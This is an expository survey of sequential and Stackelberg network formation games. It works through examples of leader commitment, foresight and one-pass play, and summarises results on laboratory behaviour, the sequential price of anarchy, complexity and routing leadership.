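The leader's guarantee depends on the follower having a single best response. If the link costs 1 and the leader buys nothing, the follower gets 0 whether or not it buys the link. In the leader's best Nash equilibrium, the follower buys the link and the leader gets 1. But if the leader commits to buying nothing, the indifferent follower may not buy either, and the leader then gets 0. Some models assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and others assume that they break ties against the leader.

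Even with ties, leading is no disadvantage if the leader can commit to a random choice among its strategies. For two-player games, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the set of payoffs a leader may receive in equilibrium, taken as a whole, is at least as high as the set the same player may receive in the simultaneous game.

### Three players and an expensive link

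Players with foresight can build a network that myopic players would never start. In the two-way flow model with three players, for example, access to each of the other players might be worth 1 and a link might cost 1.5. Starting from the empty network, a player would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 from buying one link and 2 − 3 = −1 from buying two, so myopic players buy none and the network stays empty.

Now let the players move once each, in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 3 buys a link only if players 1 and 2 are already connected, since a single link then reaches both and leaves a profit of 0.5. Player 2 can predict this. If player 1 has bought nothing, player 2 has these options:

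| Player 2's choice | Player 3's reply | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No link | No link | 0 |
| Link to player 1 | Link to player 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| Link to player 3 | No link | −0.5 |
| Links to both | No link | −1 |

If player 1 waits, player 2 links to player 1 at an initial loss, which becomes a profit when player 3 joins. Player 1 then gets 2. If player 1 bought one link instead, the remaining player would still join the pair, but player 1 would get only 0.5. Player 1 therefore waits, and the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

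Player 3 is indifferent between linking to player 1 and linking to player 2, but the choice determines whether the network could last if players were allowed to revise their links. Linking to player 1 creates a periphery-sponsored star, which is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game because a player who cut its link would lose access to two people.

If player 3 links to player 2 instead, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, and it lasts only because player 2 cannot take back its link. Player 2 now reaches player 3 through player 3's link, so its own link adds only player 1, who is worth 1, and costs 1.5. If player 2 could revise, it would cut the link and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1. If player 3 revised next, its link would cost 1.5 and reach only player 2, so it would cut the link too, leaving the network empty. If player 1 revised next instead, it would link to the remaining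 pair.

The star is also vulnerable if players sometimes switch between equally good links. Player 3 could move its link from player 1 to player 2 without lowering its payoff, and player 2 would then want to cut a link.

Suppose instead that players 2 and 3 reply to player 1 at the same time. If player 1 has bought nothing, they have two pure equilibria. Both link to player 1 in the first, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and neither buys a link in the second, which gives it 0. Player 1 could secure 0.5 by buying a link to player 2, since player 3 would then gain by joining the pair whatever player 2 did. Player 1 therefore buys nothing if it expects the better equilibrium, but buys the link if it is cautious. Coniglio (2018) studies games of this kind, in which the followers reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and finds that the cautious leader's problem is computationally much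 harder.

So player 1 can no longer guarantee itself the best Nash equilibrium's payoff by moving first and committing to its choice in that equilibrium. When the followers move in turn, player 2 avoids the coordination problem by linking first.

### Four players and the last mover

Charroin solves a four-player version of the two-way flow model without decay, in which players may differ in their linking costs or in how much others value access to them. Each player moves once, sees all earlier links, and may link to anyone, including players who have yet to move. A player who is indifferent between targets links to the one who moved earliest.

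In the first set of cases, access to any player is worth *V*, and players move in order of their link costs, cheapest first.

| Link costs | Links bought |
|---|---|
| All below *V* | Player 4 buys all three |
| Players 1 to 3 below *V*, player 4 between *V* and 3*V* | Player 3 buys two, player 4 buys one |
| Player 1 below *V*, the others between *V* and 2*V* | Players 2, 3 and 4 each link to player 1 |
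| All between *V* and 2*V* | Players 2, 3 and 4 each link to player 1 |

When every link costs less than *V*, the last player gains by connecting to anyone it cannot yet reach. The others know this, so they buy nothing. The result is a centre-sponsored star, as in Bala and Goyal's random process, but the order of moves determines who becomes the centre. In Charroin's example, *V* = 5 and players 1 to 4 face costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per link. Player 4 pays 12 for three links, although player 1 could have bought three for 3. Player 4 is left with a payoff of 3, and each of the others gets 15.

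In the second row, player 4 will pay to join a group of three but will not connect the other players one by one. Player 3 therefore has to connect players 1 and 2 itself, and player 4 then joins. The last player to move has no one to pass costs on to, and each earlier player pays only for links that later players will not buy.

In the last row, which extends the three-player example, the outcome depends on how player 3 breaks ties. If players 1 and 2 have both bought nothing, player 3 gains equally by linking to either of them, because player 4 will join the pair. If player 3 would choose player 1, player 2 must link to player 1 on its own turn to avoid being left alone. If player 3 would choose player 2, player 2 does better by waiting, and player 1 must buy a link itself to avoid being left alone. With *V* = 1 and a link cost of 1.5 for everyone, this reduces player 1's payoff from 3 to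 1.5. Both outcomes are subgame-perfect, so the first mover's advantage here depends partly on the assumption that indifferent players favour it.

Charroin also lets players differ in value, with the most valuable moving first and everyone paying the same for a link. If all the values exceed the link cost, the last player again buys every link. Another result, for a case where every value is below the link cost but above two thirds of it, needs correcting. Charroin has player 3 link to player 1 and player 4 link to players 1 and 2. Player 4 would not buy the second link, because it reaches only player 2, who is worth less than the link costs. Backward induction instead has players 2, 3 and 4 buy one link each.

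### People who move in turn

The prediction for cheap links matched laboratory play poorly. In *The effect of sequentiality and heterogeneity in network formation games* (Charroin, 2016), 160 people played in fixed groups of five for ten rounds, moving in a new random order each round. Access to another player was usually worth 35 points, and a link cost 25. In theory, the last player should buy four links and earn 40 points, while everyone else earns 140.

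None of the 320 networks was this star. About 81% connected all five people with exactly four links, but the players shared the cost. They bought exactly one link in 72% of their turns and more than one in fewer than 3%. When nobody had yet linked to them, players other than the special ones described below rarely waited, buying nothing in fewer than 10% of such turns.

Waiting was risky because later players refused 45 times to connect someone who had not paid, even though linking to that person would have earned them a profit of 10 points. A player who expects everyone else to be connected gets 115 points by buying one link. Waiting brings 140 points if someone else pays and 0 if nobody does, so it is better only if the chance of exclusion is below about 18%. Buying a link early can therefore be sensible for a selfish player who expects others to punish free riders.

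Charroin attributes the refusals to fairness and explains them with a standard model of envy. In the predicted star, the last player earns 100 points less than each of the others. If the last player counts every point of this gap as a loss of more than 0.4 points, it would rather buy no links than all four. Repetition, which a single-round theory leaves out, may also have played a part, because groups stayed together and excluded players bought links more often in later rounds.

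In two of the four treatments, access to one member of the group, the special player, was worth 50 points instead of 35. In theory, this should make no difference, because reaching that player through others is just as good as a direct link. Yet the special player received about 1.8 links per round, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for each of the others, and bought no links in 80% to 90% of turns. The first link in a round usually went to the special player. Charroin interprets this choice as insurance, since later players would also want to connect to that player.

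### A leading firm and its rivals

Moving first can also help a firm that uses links to lower its costs. In *Non Cooperative Stackelberg Network Formation*, Larrosa (2014) studies an industry of *n* firms in which one firm chooses its links first. The others see these links and choose their own, then all firms compete simultaneously. A link lets the firm that buys it learn from another firm, for instance by studying its patents or accounts. That firm cannot refuse the link and learns nothing in return.

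A firm with *k* links produces each unit at a cost of γ₀ − γ*k* and pays δ for each link. If firms compete by choosing quantities, the market price is α minus total output, and firm *i* produces

qᵢ = (α − γ₀ + nγkᵢ − γK₋ᵢ) / (n + 1),

where K₋ᵢ is the number of links that all the other firms own together. Its profit before paying for links is qᵢ². Each new link is worth more than the last, because the saving applies to a larger output.

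Larrosa derives two threshold values of δ for each type of firm. Below the lower threshold, the firm links to everyone, and above the upper threshold it links to no one. According to Larrosa, the leader has both the highest and the lowest of the four thresholds. There is then a range of costs at which only the leader buys links. For followers, the upper threshold is

4γ(α − γ₀ + γ(n − 1)) / (n + 1)².

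These results assume that α − γ₀ > (n − 1)²γ, which ensures that the formula gives no firm a negative output. Larrosa's own example does not meet this condition. It has α = 200, γ₀ = 50, γ = 0.2, *n* = 100 and δ = 1, so the left side is 150 and the right side is 99² × 0.2 = 1,960.2. If one firm had no links and all the others linked to everyone, the formula would give that firm an output of about −17.9. With these values of α, γ₀ and γ, the condition holds for at most 28 firms.

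Larrosa concludes that the leader in this example buys 99 links and the followers buy none. Outputs in that network are positive, about 21.1 for the leader and 1.3 for each follower, so the failed condition alone does not rule it out. The larger problem is that the followers' threshold, here only 0.013, is based on the assumption that all followers always own the same number of links. If one follower alone bought 99 links, its output would rise to 20.9 and its profit, after paying for the links, would rise from 1.7 to about 338. The star around the leader is therefore not an equilibrium when followers choose separately.

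The thresholds also leave out the main benefit of commitment. Larrosa tests each firm's choice while holding the other firms' links fixed, but a Stackelberg leader would choose its links to influence the followers' choices.

Commitment has a clearer role when firms compete on price and all customers buy from the cheapest firm. Larrosa finds that the leader links to everyone if δ < γ(α − γ₀), where the right-hand side is 30 in the example, and that the followers never buy links. Once the leader has every possible link, a follower with fewer links has higher costs and sells nothing. If a follower had just as many, competition would push the price down to cost, and the follower could not recover what it paid for the links. In the simultaneous version, which Billand and Bravard studied in 2004, one firm also buys all the links when they are cheap, but it could be any firm.

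### Refusing a link that would pay now

Foresight can also stop a network from growing. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003), a reprint of the 1988 work that introduced their game of permanent links, gives an example in which one player alone produces nothing, two connected players produce 60, and three produce 72. The players divide the total according to the Myerson value.

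| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 44 | 14 | 14 |
| All three | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the second row, player 1 adds nothing if it joins first, 60 if it joins second and 72 if it joins third, so its Myerson value is the average, 44.

Suppose players 1 and 2 have linked. If players 1 and 3 were myopic, they would link next, because each would gain 14. Players 2 and 3 would then link to gain 10 each, leaving everyone with 24. Player 1 foresees this and would rather keep its 30, so it refuses player 3. Player 2 refuses for the same reason. Only one link forms, and the players produce 60 instead of 72.

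Player 1 would accept the link with player 3 if players 2 and 3 could commit to not linking with each other. But the game gives them no way to do so, and player 1 cannot withdraw from its link with player 3 once it has formed.

Predictions of this kind require later players to see what earlier ones did. In *Sequential competition and the strategic origins of preferential attachment* (Mandel and Venel, 2022), players enter a network one at a time and each forms one link to an earlier player. If entrants see every existing link, backward induction gives an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, because the next player replies to whichever link it sees.

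Mandel and Venel then let entrants see how their predecessors divided their efforts among possible targets, but not yet which links resulted. Each entrant wants the same target as its successor and a different one from its predecessor. If its target were predictable, its successor would avoid it, so each entrant spreads its efforts over the whole network. When the cost of linking to a player is inversely proportional to the number of links that player has, players attract new links in proportion to the links they already have. Researchers usually produce this pattern, called preferential attachment, by assuming that entrants choose targets at random, with probability proportional to each target's existing links.

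### Revising plans instead of links

Backward induction finds what players with foresight would do, but players may also reach an equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose they play the same one-pass game many times and revise their plans between rounds. A plan specifies a choice after every possible history, including histories that never occur. In the three-player example, player 1 has one decision to plan, player 2 has four, and player 3 has sixteen.

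Milchtaich (2017), in *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, shows that every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves is weakly acyclic under best responses, a result Kukushkin proved first. From any starting set of plans, some sequence of best responses therefore leads to an equilibrium, but other sequences can cycle.

In a small linking game with the same structure as Milchtaich's example, player 1 asks player 2 for a link at one of two sites, A or B. If player 2 accepts, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1.

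| Player 1 asks at | Player 2's plan | Next revision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse at A, accept at B | Player 1 asks at B |
| B | Refuse at A, accept at B | Player 2 swaps both answers |
| B | Accept at A, refuse at B | Player 1 asks at A |
| A | Accept at A, refuse at B | Player 2 swaps both answers |

Each revision raises the revising player's payoff by 1, the most it could gain, and the fourth returns both players to their original plans. The cycle depends on player 2 changing an answer that has no effect at the time. When player 1 asks at B, player 2 only needs to refuse at B, but it also switches to accepting at A. This doesn't lower its payoff while nobody asks at A, but it gives player 1 a reason to move there. If player 2 changed only the answer that mattered, it would refuse at both sites and play would stop.

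Milchtaich calls a change of plan parsimonious if every partial version of it would give the player a lower payoff. No sequence of parsimonious improvements can cycle. If one did, only one player's choices would keep changing in some part of the game. Each change would have to raise that player's payoff from that part while the others' choices there stayed fixed, so the player could never return to an earlier plan. When each player has only one decision to plan, every change is parsimonious, so every sequence of improving moves eventually ends.

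Revision can stop at an equilibrium that backward induction does not select. In the two-player link game, suppose the follower plans never to buy and the leader buys the link. The leader would lose by waiting, and the follower already gets 1, the highest payoff available. Neither revises, so the follower never has to carry out its empty threat.

### A leader who keeps revising

A player who moves first in every round but can change its choice in the next has not committed. Etesami (2018), in *A Simple Framework for Stability Analysis of State-Dependent Networks of Heterogeneous Agents*, describes a game between a network designer and *n* followers as a Stackelberg game, but lets the designer revise in this way. Each follower *i* chooses a position xᵢ, such as an opinion or a location, and has the cost

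Σⱼ λᵢⱼ ((xᵢ − xⱼ)² − ε²),

where λᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. Each follower also has a permanent link of strength 1 to itself. The designer chooses the other links to minimise the followers' total cost.

In each round, the designer links followers who are less than ε apart, and every follower then moves to the average position of itself and the followers it is linked to. These moves never raise the total cost. Etesami proves that at any limit point of the process, the designer's network is a best response to the followers' positions, and each follower's position is a best response to the network and the other followers. These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, although Etesami calls the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader would instead choose a network by anticipating the positions followers would take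 in response to each option.

Even with only two followers, a designer who responds to current positions can end up with a higher total cost than one who commits first. Suppose ε = 1 and the followers start at 0 and 3. With no link between them, the total cost is −2, which comes from their links to themselves. Adding a link at full strength would raise the total by 2 × (9 − 1) = 16 at their current positions, so a designer who responds to those positions never adds it, and the followers stay where they are. If the designer committed to the link, both followers would move to 1.5 and the total cost would fall to −4.

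In another of Etesami's examples, the designer must keep all followers connected, and cost depends only on the squared distances between linked followers. The followers then converge to a single position, where the total cost is 0. No network gives a lower cost, so the designer would gain nothing by committing.

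## Whether commitment and foresight lower the cost of the network

In the earlier example, three players share a start and a destination, joined by one edge that costs 3 and another that costs 1.2. Best-response dynamics cannot leave the equilibrium in which all three use the more expensive edge. Suppose one player commits to the cheaper edge anyway, and the others then revise their choices myopically.

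| Step | Leader pays | Second player pays | Third player pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the expensive edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The leader commits to the cheap edge | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| The second player follows | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| The third player follows | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The leader loses 0.2 at first but ends up saving 0.6. Its commitment moves the group past the rise in the potential function that stops myopic players. The followers need no foresight because each gains immediately by switching.

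The leader must stay committed until a second player joins it. If it could revise before then, it would go back to the expensive edge to save 0.2. Once the second player has joined, the leader pays 0.6 and has no reason to leave. The others must also be free to revise. If they were bound to the expensive edge, the leader's move would only raise its own cost by 0.2 and each of theirs by 0.5.

In a larger group, one leader may not be enough. Suppose 100 players use an edge that costs 100, and a parallel edge costs 10. If eight players commit to the cheaper edge, a ninth would pay 10/9, or about 1.11, by joining them but 100/92, or about 1.09, by staying. Nobody follows, and the total cost rises to 110 because the players now pay for both edges. If nine players commit, a tenth would pay 1 by joining them and about 1.10 by staying. Everyone then follows, and the total falls to 10.

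### The sequential price of anarchy

In one-pass play, the players start with no network, so they have no bad equilibrium to escape. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, proposed measuring the result by the sequential price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst subgame-perfect outcome divided by the lowest possible total cost. This ratio is 1 in the two-edge example. If the first player takes the cheap edge, the others will follow, so the first player pays 0.4, the least it could pay in any outcome.

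Myopic players who arrive one at a time would also choose the cheap edge in that example. Foresight makes a difference when an option is worthwhile only if several players share it. Suppose each of ten players can use a private machine that costs 1 or a shared machine that costs 1.1 in total, split equally among its users. Myopic players all choose their private machines, for a total of 10, because the first user of the shared machine would pay 1.1. A first player with foresight chooses the shared machine, since the next player will then prefer paying at most 0.55 to paying 1. All ten share it for 0.11 each.

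In a machine cost-sharing game, each player chooses one machine from their own list and splits its price equally with its other users. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, the total cost of one-pass play with *n* players is at most H(n) times the minimum. The same bound applies to the best Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with the machine whose price, divided by the number of players who could use it, is lowest. No player can pay less than this share. The last of the machine's possible users will choose it if all the others have. The one before foresees this and chooses it too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. The argument then applies again to the remaining players. The outcome is the same as that of a standard greedy algorithm for the set cover problem, which costs at most H(n) times the minimum. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because the last player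 always makes a best response and any player could have moved last without changing the outcome.

Foresight cannot remove the loss when even the best equilibrium costs more than the optimal network. In the earlier example with two private routes and a shared one, player 1 foresees that player 2 will not share, so it takes its own private route, and the total cost is the same as in the only Nash equilibrium.

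### Paying for a detour to attract company

When players choose paths through a network, one-pass play can produce a network cheaper than any Nash equilibrium. Wang's 2023 National Taiwan University thesis, *On the Sequential Price of Anarchy in Network Formation Game*, describes games in which a player takes a detour so that another player will share its costs.

In one version, players 1 and 2 are travelling to the same destination, and player 1 moves first. Player 1 has a direct edge that costs 2, and player 2 has one that costs 11.3. Player 2 can also reach a junction for 10, cross from there to player 1's starting point for 0.4, and share player 1's edge.

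If player 1 uses only its direct edge, player 2 would pay 10 + 0.4 + 1 = 11.4 to join it, so player 2 travels alone for 11.3. But if player 1 first goes to the junction and back, it pays half the price of the crossing. Player 2 then pays only 10 + 0.2 + 1 = 11.2 to join, and does so. Player 1's cost falls from 2 to 1.2, and the total falls from 13.3 to 12.4.

The only Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game costs 13.3, because player 1 can always save money by dropping the detour. Player 1 persuades player 2 to use the crossing by committing to pay for part of it. Wang considers such detours unrealistic and excludes them from the rest of the thesis by allowing only paths that never visit the same point twice.

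### A leader who chooses the more expensive network

Even with that restriction, a leader may gain slightly by choosing a network that costs the follower much more. Wang constructs such cases on a ring. In the smallest case, the ring connects player 1's starting point, player 2's starting point and a common destination. Player 1's edge to the destination costs 5.9, player 2's costs 4, and the edge between the two starting points costs 1. Player 1 moves first.

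| Player 1's route | Player 2's reply | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Through player 1's starting point | 2.95 | 3.95 | 6.9 |
| Through player 2's starting point | Direct | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If player 1 goes direct, player 2 can pay 4 to travel alone or 1 + 2.95 = 3.95 to join player 1, so it joins. If player 1 goes through player 2's starting point, the two share the edge that costs 4. Player 1 therefore goes direct, which saves it 0.05 and costs player 2 an extra 1.95.

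A myopic first mover would compare 5.9 for the direct edge with 1 + 4 = 5 for the other route and take the other route, which is better for the group. Both networks in the table are Nash equilibria, so foresight here leads to the higher-cost of two stable networks. If player 2 moved first, it would take its direct edge, player 1 would join it, and the total would be 5.

As the price of 5.9 approaches 6, the ratio of the two totals approaches 7/5. Wang extends the construction to *n* players who move in order around the ring, with prices set so that each player slightly prefers the direction that uses the most expensive edge. The ratio is about 1.66 for three players and grows in proportion to log *n*. By contrast, earlier work that Wang cites shows that the best Nash equilibrium on a ring never costs more than 1.5 times the minimum.

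### Ties that work as threats

When players are indifferent between options, one-pass play can lead to a worse outcome than every Nash equilibrium. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives an example with three players and two identical resources. A player has a cost of 2 when alone on a resource and 1 when sharing it with one or both of the others.

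Suppose player 3 always copies player 2, and player 2 always avoids player 1's choice. Player 2 pays 1 whichever resource it picks, because player 3 will join it. Player 3 also pays 1, the least it can pay, so neither player has a reason to change its plan. Player 1 pays 2 whatever it does, so the total is 4. In every Nash equilibrium, all three players use the same resource and the total is 3.

The outcome depends on player 2 being indifferent between sharing with one other player and sharing with two. If sharing among three cost each player 0.99, player 2 would join player 1, and player 3 would join them both. Groenland and Schäfer prove that one-pass play always gives the lowest total cost when all players have the same options, sharing never raises anyone's cost, and there are no ties.

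This result requires players to anticipate all later moves. In another example, ten players choose in turn between option A, whose price of 10 is split equally among its users, and option B, which costs 11 for a lone user and 2 each for two or more. Myopic players choose A, because the first compares 10 with 11, and their total cost is 10. If each player also anticipates the next player's move, the first compares 5 with 2 and chooses B. The rest follow, and the total is 20. With full foresight, the players compare 1 with 2 and choose A again. However, looking further ahead never raises the total if each option's cost is an equally split price plus a fixed fee per user, there are no ties, and everyone has the same options.

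Paes Leme and colleagues stated that their H(n) bound for machine cost sharing also holds with ties. But Bilò, Flammini and colleagues found in *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior* (2013) that one-pass play can cost at least (n + 1)/2 times the minimum when each player chooses a single resource. With 100 players, that ratio is at least 50.5, while H(n) is about 5.2. For fair cost sharing in general, they place the sequential price of anarchy between n + 1 − H(n) and n, so it is at least 95.8 for 100 players.

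The ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost cannot exceed *n* in any fair-cost game. A player can always take the path it would have in a cheapest network, and even if it shares that path with nobody, it pays at most the cost of that whole network. The table compares the worst-case ratios.

| Game | Best Nash equilibrium | Worst Nash equilibrium | Worst one-pass outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine per player, no ties | At most H(n) | *n* | At most H(n) |
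| One machine per player, ties allowed | At most H(n) | *n* | At least (n + 1)/2 |
| Ring | 1.5 | *n* | Between order log *n* and *n* |
| Any undirected network | Between 2.245 and order log *n* | *n* | Between order log *n* and *n* |
| Any directed network | H(n) | *n* | *n* |

Paes Leme and colleagues expected foresight to bring an exponential improvement in general cost-sharing games too. The result in the last row, which Wang attributes to unpublished work by Chen and colleagues, rules this out for directed networks. The question is still open for undirected networks, partly because two players who start at the same point may share an edge, separate and meet again, so the network they build need not be a tree.

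Foresight can do even more harm when sharing an edge slows its users down. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues, 2019) studies players who travel between the same two points on links whose delay is proportional to the number of users. The total delay in every Nash equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum, but in a one-pass outcome it can be on the order of √n times the minimum. In the paper's construction, all players follow a plan that is bad for the group, and later players choose routes that punish anyone who departs from it. The punishment is credible because it adds no delay for the players who carry it out.

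In the same routing game with only two players, foresight lowers the worst-case cost. One-pass play costs at most 7/5 of the minimum, compared with 8/5 for the worst Nash equilibrium.

### How hard it is to foresee the outcome

These results assume that players can work out everyone's replies. In machine cost sharing without ties, the greedy method makes this easy, and players do not need to know the order of moves. For congestion games in general, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that computing a subgame-perfect outcome is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof encodes a game in which players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, some wanting it to be true and others false. Deciding who can force a win in that game is itself PSPACE-complete.

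Correa and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for two players in their routing game, where the first player is a Stackelberg leader. In their construction, the leader can keep the follower off a certain part of the network by using every link there that the follower might take, but this makes the leader's own journey longer. The shortest route that does this visits every point exactly once, if such a route exists, and deciding whether a graph has one is a classic NP-hard problem. A Nash equilibrium of the same routing game is easy to compute.

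Fair-cost network design is a special case of congestion games, so a hardness result for congestion games in general may not apply to it. Still, the result means that any fast method for predicting one-pass play in network design would have to use the structure of cost sharing.

### Controlling some of the players

If a planner can fix some players' paths, and not just choose who moves next, the other players do not need foresight. Flammini, Moscardelli and Fanelli (2013), in *Stackelberg strategies for network design games*, study fair-cost games in which a planner fixes the paths of at most a fraction α of the *n* players, and the others then reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves. They show that suitable choices lower the price of anarchy below *n*, and give strategies computable in polynomial time.

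A short calculation shows why controlling a fixed fraction of the players can be enough, however many there are. Suppose the planner selects each player independently with probability α and assigns the selected players their paths in a cheapest network. If *x* players use an edge of price *c* in that network, and the planner controls *L* of them, then each of the other *x* − *L* players could use the edge for at most *c*/(*L* + 1).

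In equilibrium, no free player pays more than it would pay by switching to its path in the cheapest network. The free players' total payments are therefore at most the sum of c(x − L)/(L + 1) over that network's edges, where c is an edge's cost, x is the number of players whose paths in that network use it, and L is the number of those players who are controlled. If a fraction α of players is controlled, (x − L)/(L + 1) averages at most 1/α − 1, so the free players pay on average at most that multiple of the minimum cost. They pay for every edge that no controlled player uses, and the remaining edges cost at most the minimum. The average total is therefore at most 1/α times the minimum. Controlling 10% of the players limits it to ten times the minimum, regardless of the number of players.

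In *Constant Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games via Public Service Advertising*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam obtain a guarantee of the same order for players who buy links to shorten their routes. If a fraction α of the players cooperates with an advertising campaign, the social cost is at most order 1/α times the minimum. These players need to devote only a small part of their link budgets to the campaign, and a version of the method works even if the organiser does not know α.

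Balcan, Blum and Mansour studied a weaker form of influence, which Paes Leme and colleagues summarise. A central authority advertises a strategy to each player, who either adopts it with some constant probability or makes a best response. Within a polynomial number of steps, play in cost-sharing games with *m* resources reaches a state whose cost is at most about log(n) × log(nm) times the minimum. In consensus games, where players choose one of two sides and incur a cost for each neighbour on the other side, play reaches the optimum if players adopt the advertised choice with probability at least one half.

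Random experimentation is not an adequate substitute for advising players on good strategies. Balcan, Blum and Mansour found machine cost-sharing games in which no form of noise in the players' choices brings the cost below n/log *n* times the minimum in a polynomial number of steps. But their advice method requires an authority that can compute good strategies and that players trust to some extent. It also fails in some scheduling games where a job's running time depends on the machine.

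### Effort and traffic on a fixed network

The controlled players in these models act in the group's interest, but a leader usually acts in its own. In two models where the network is already in place, a selfish leader can make everyone better off or raise the total cost, depending on how its action affects the others.

Zhou and Chen (2013), in *The benefit of sequentiality in social networks*, study players who choose how much effort to make. Player *i* receives

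αᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + δ Σⱼ gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where xᵢ is the player's effort, αᵢ is its ability, gᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to *j*, and δ > 0 is the strength of the network effect. Efforts are complements: the harder a player's neighbours work, the more its own work pays.

Suppose two linked players each have an ability of 1, and δgᵢⱼ is 0.5. If they choose at the same time, each makes an effort of 2 and gets a payoff of 2. If player 1 leads, it knows that player 2 will respond with an effort of 1 + 0.5x₁, so it chooses 3 and player 2 chooses 2.5. The leader's payoff rises to 2.25 and the follower's to 3.125. The follower gains more because it benefits from the leader's extra effort without working as hard.

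Zhou and Chen prove that on any network with complementary efforts, every player works harder when some players lead than when all choose at once. Total effort rises whenever some players move in turn instead of simultaneously, so it is highest when they all move one by one. With only two stages, choosing the best leaders is a Max-Cut problem, because the aim is to have as many strong links as possible between leaders and followers. In a star, the centre should lead. If all players are linked to each other and equally able, half should lead.

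In routing, a leader's extra traffic slows the other users. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) gives an example with two firms that divide their traffic between two links. Firm 1 has 0.6 units of traffic and firm 2 has 0.4. The delay on link 1 equals the total traffic on it, and the delay on link 2 is always 1.2. Each firm minimises its total delay, which is its traffic on each link multiplied by that link's delay, summed over both links.

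| | Firm 1 on link 1 | Firm 2 on link 1 | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Firm 1 leads | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

When firm 1 commits all its traffic to link 1, firm 2 moves a quarter of its traffic to the slower link. This lowers firm 1's cost by 0.02 and raises firm 2's by 0.07. Total cost would be lowest, at 0.84, if link 1 carried 0.6 units. Link 1 already carries more than that when the firms choose at the same time, and it carries even more when firm 1 commits first.

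The total rises by about 5.7% in this example. For two firms and any number of parallel links with linear delays, Goldberg and Polpinit prove that leadership raises the total by at most 32.2%. If every link's delay is proportional to its traffic, leadership has no effect on the total.

Firm 1's strategy also depends on facing a single firm. If firm 2's traffic came from many small independent users, each would stay on link 1 as long as that link's delay was below 1.2. Even with all the traffic on link 1, the delay would be 1, so firm 1 could not make them switch. Firm 1 would do best to put 0.4 units on link 1, as it does without leadership, and the total would remain 0.88.
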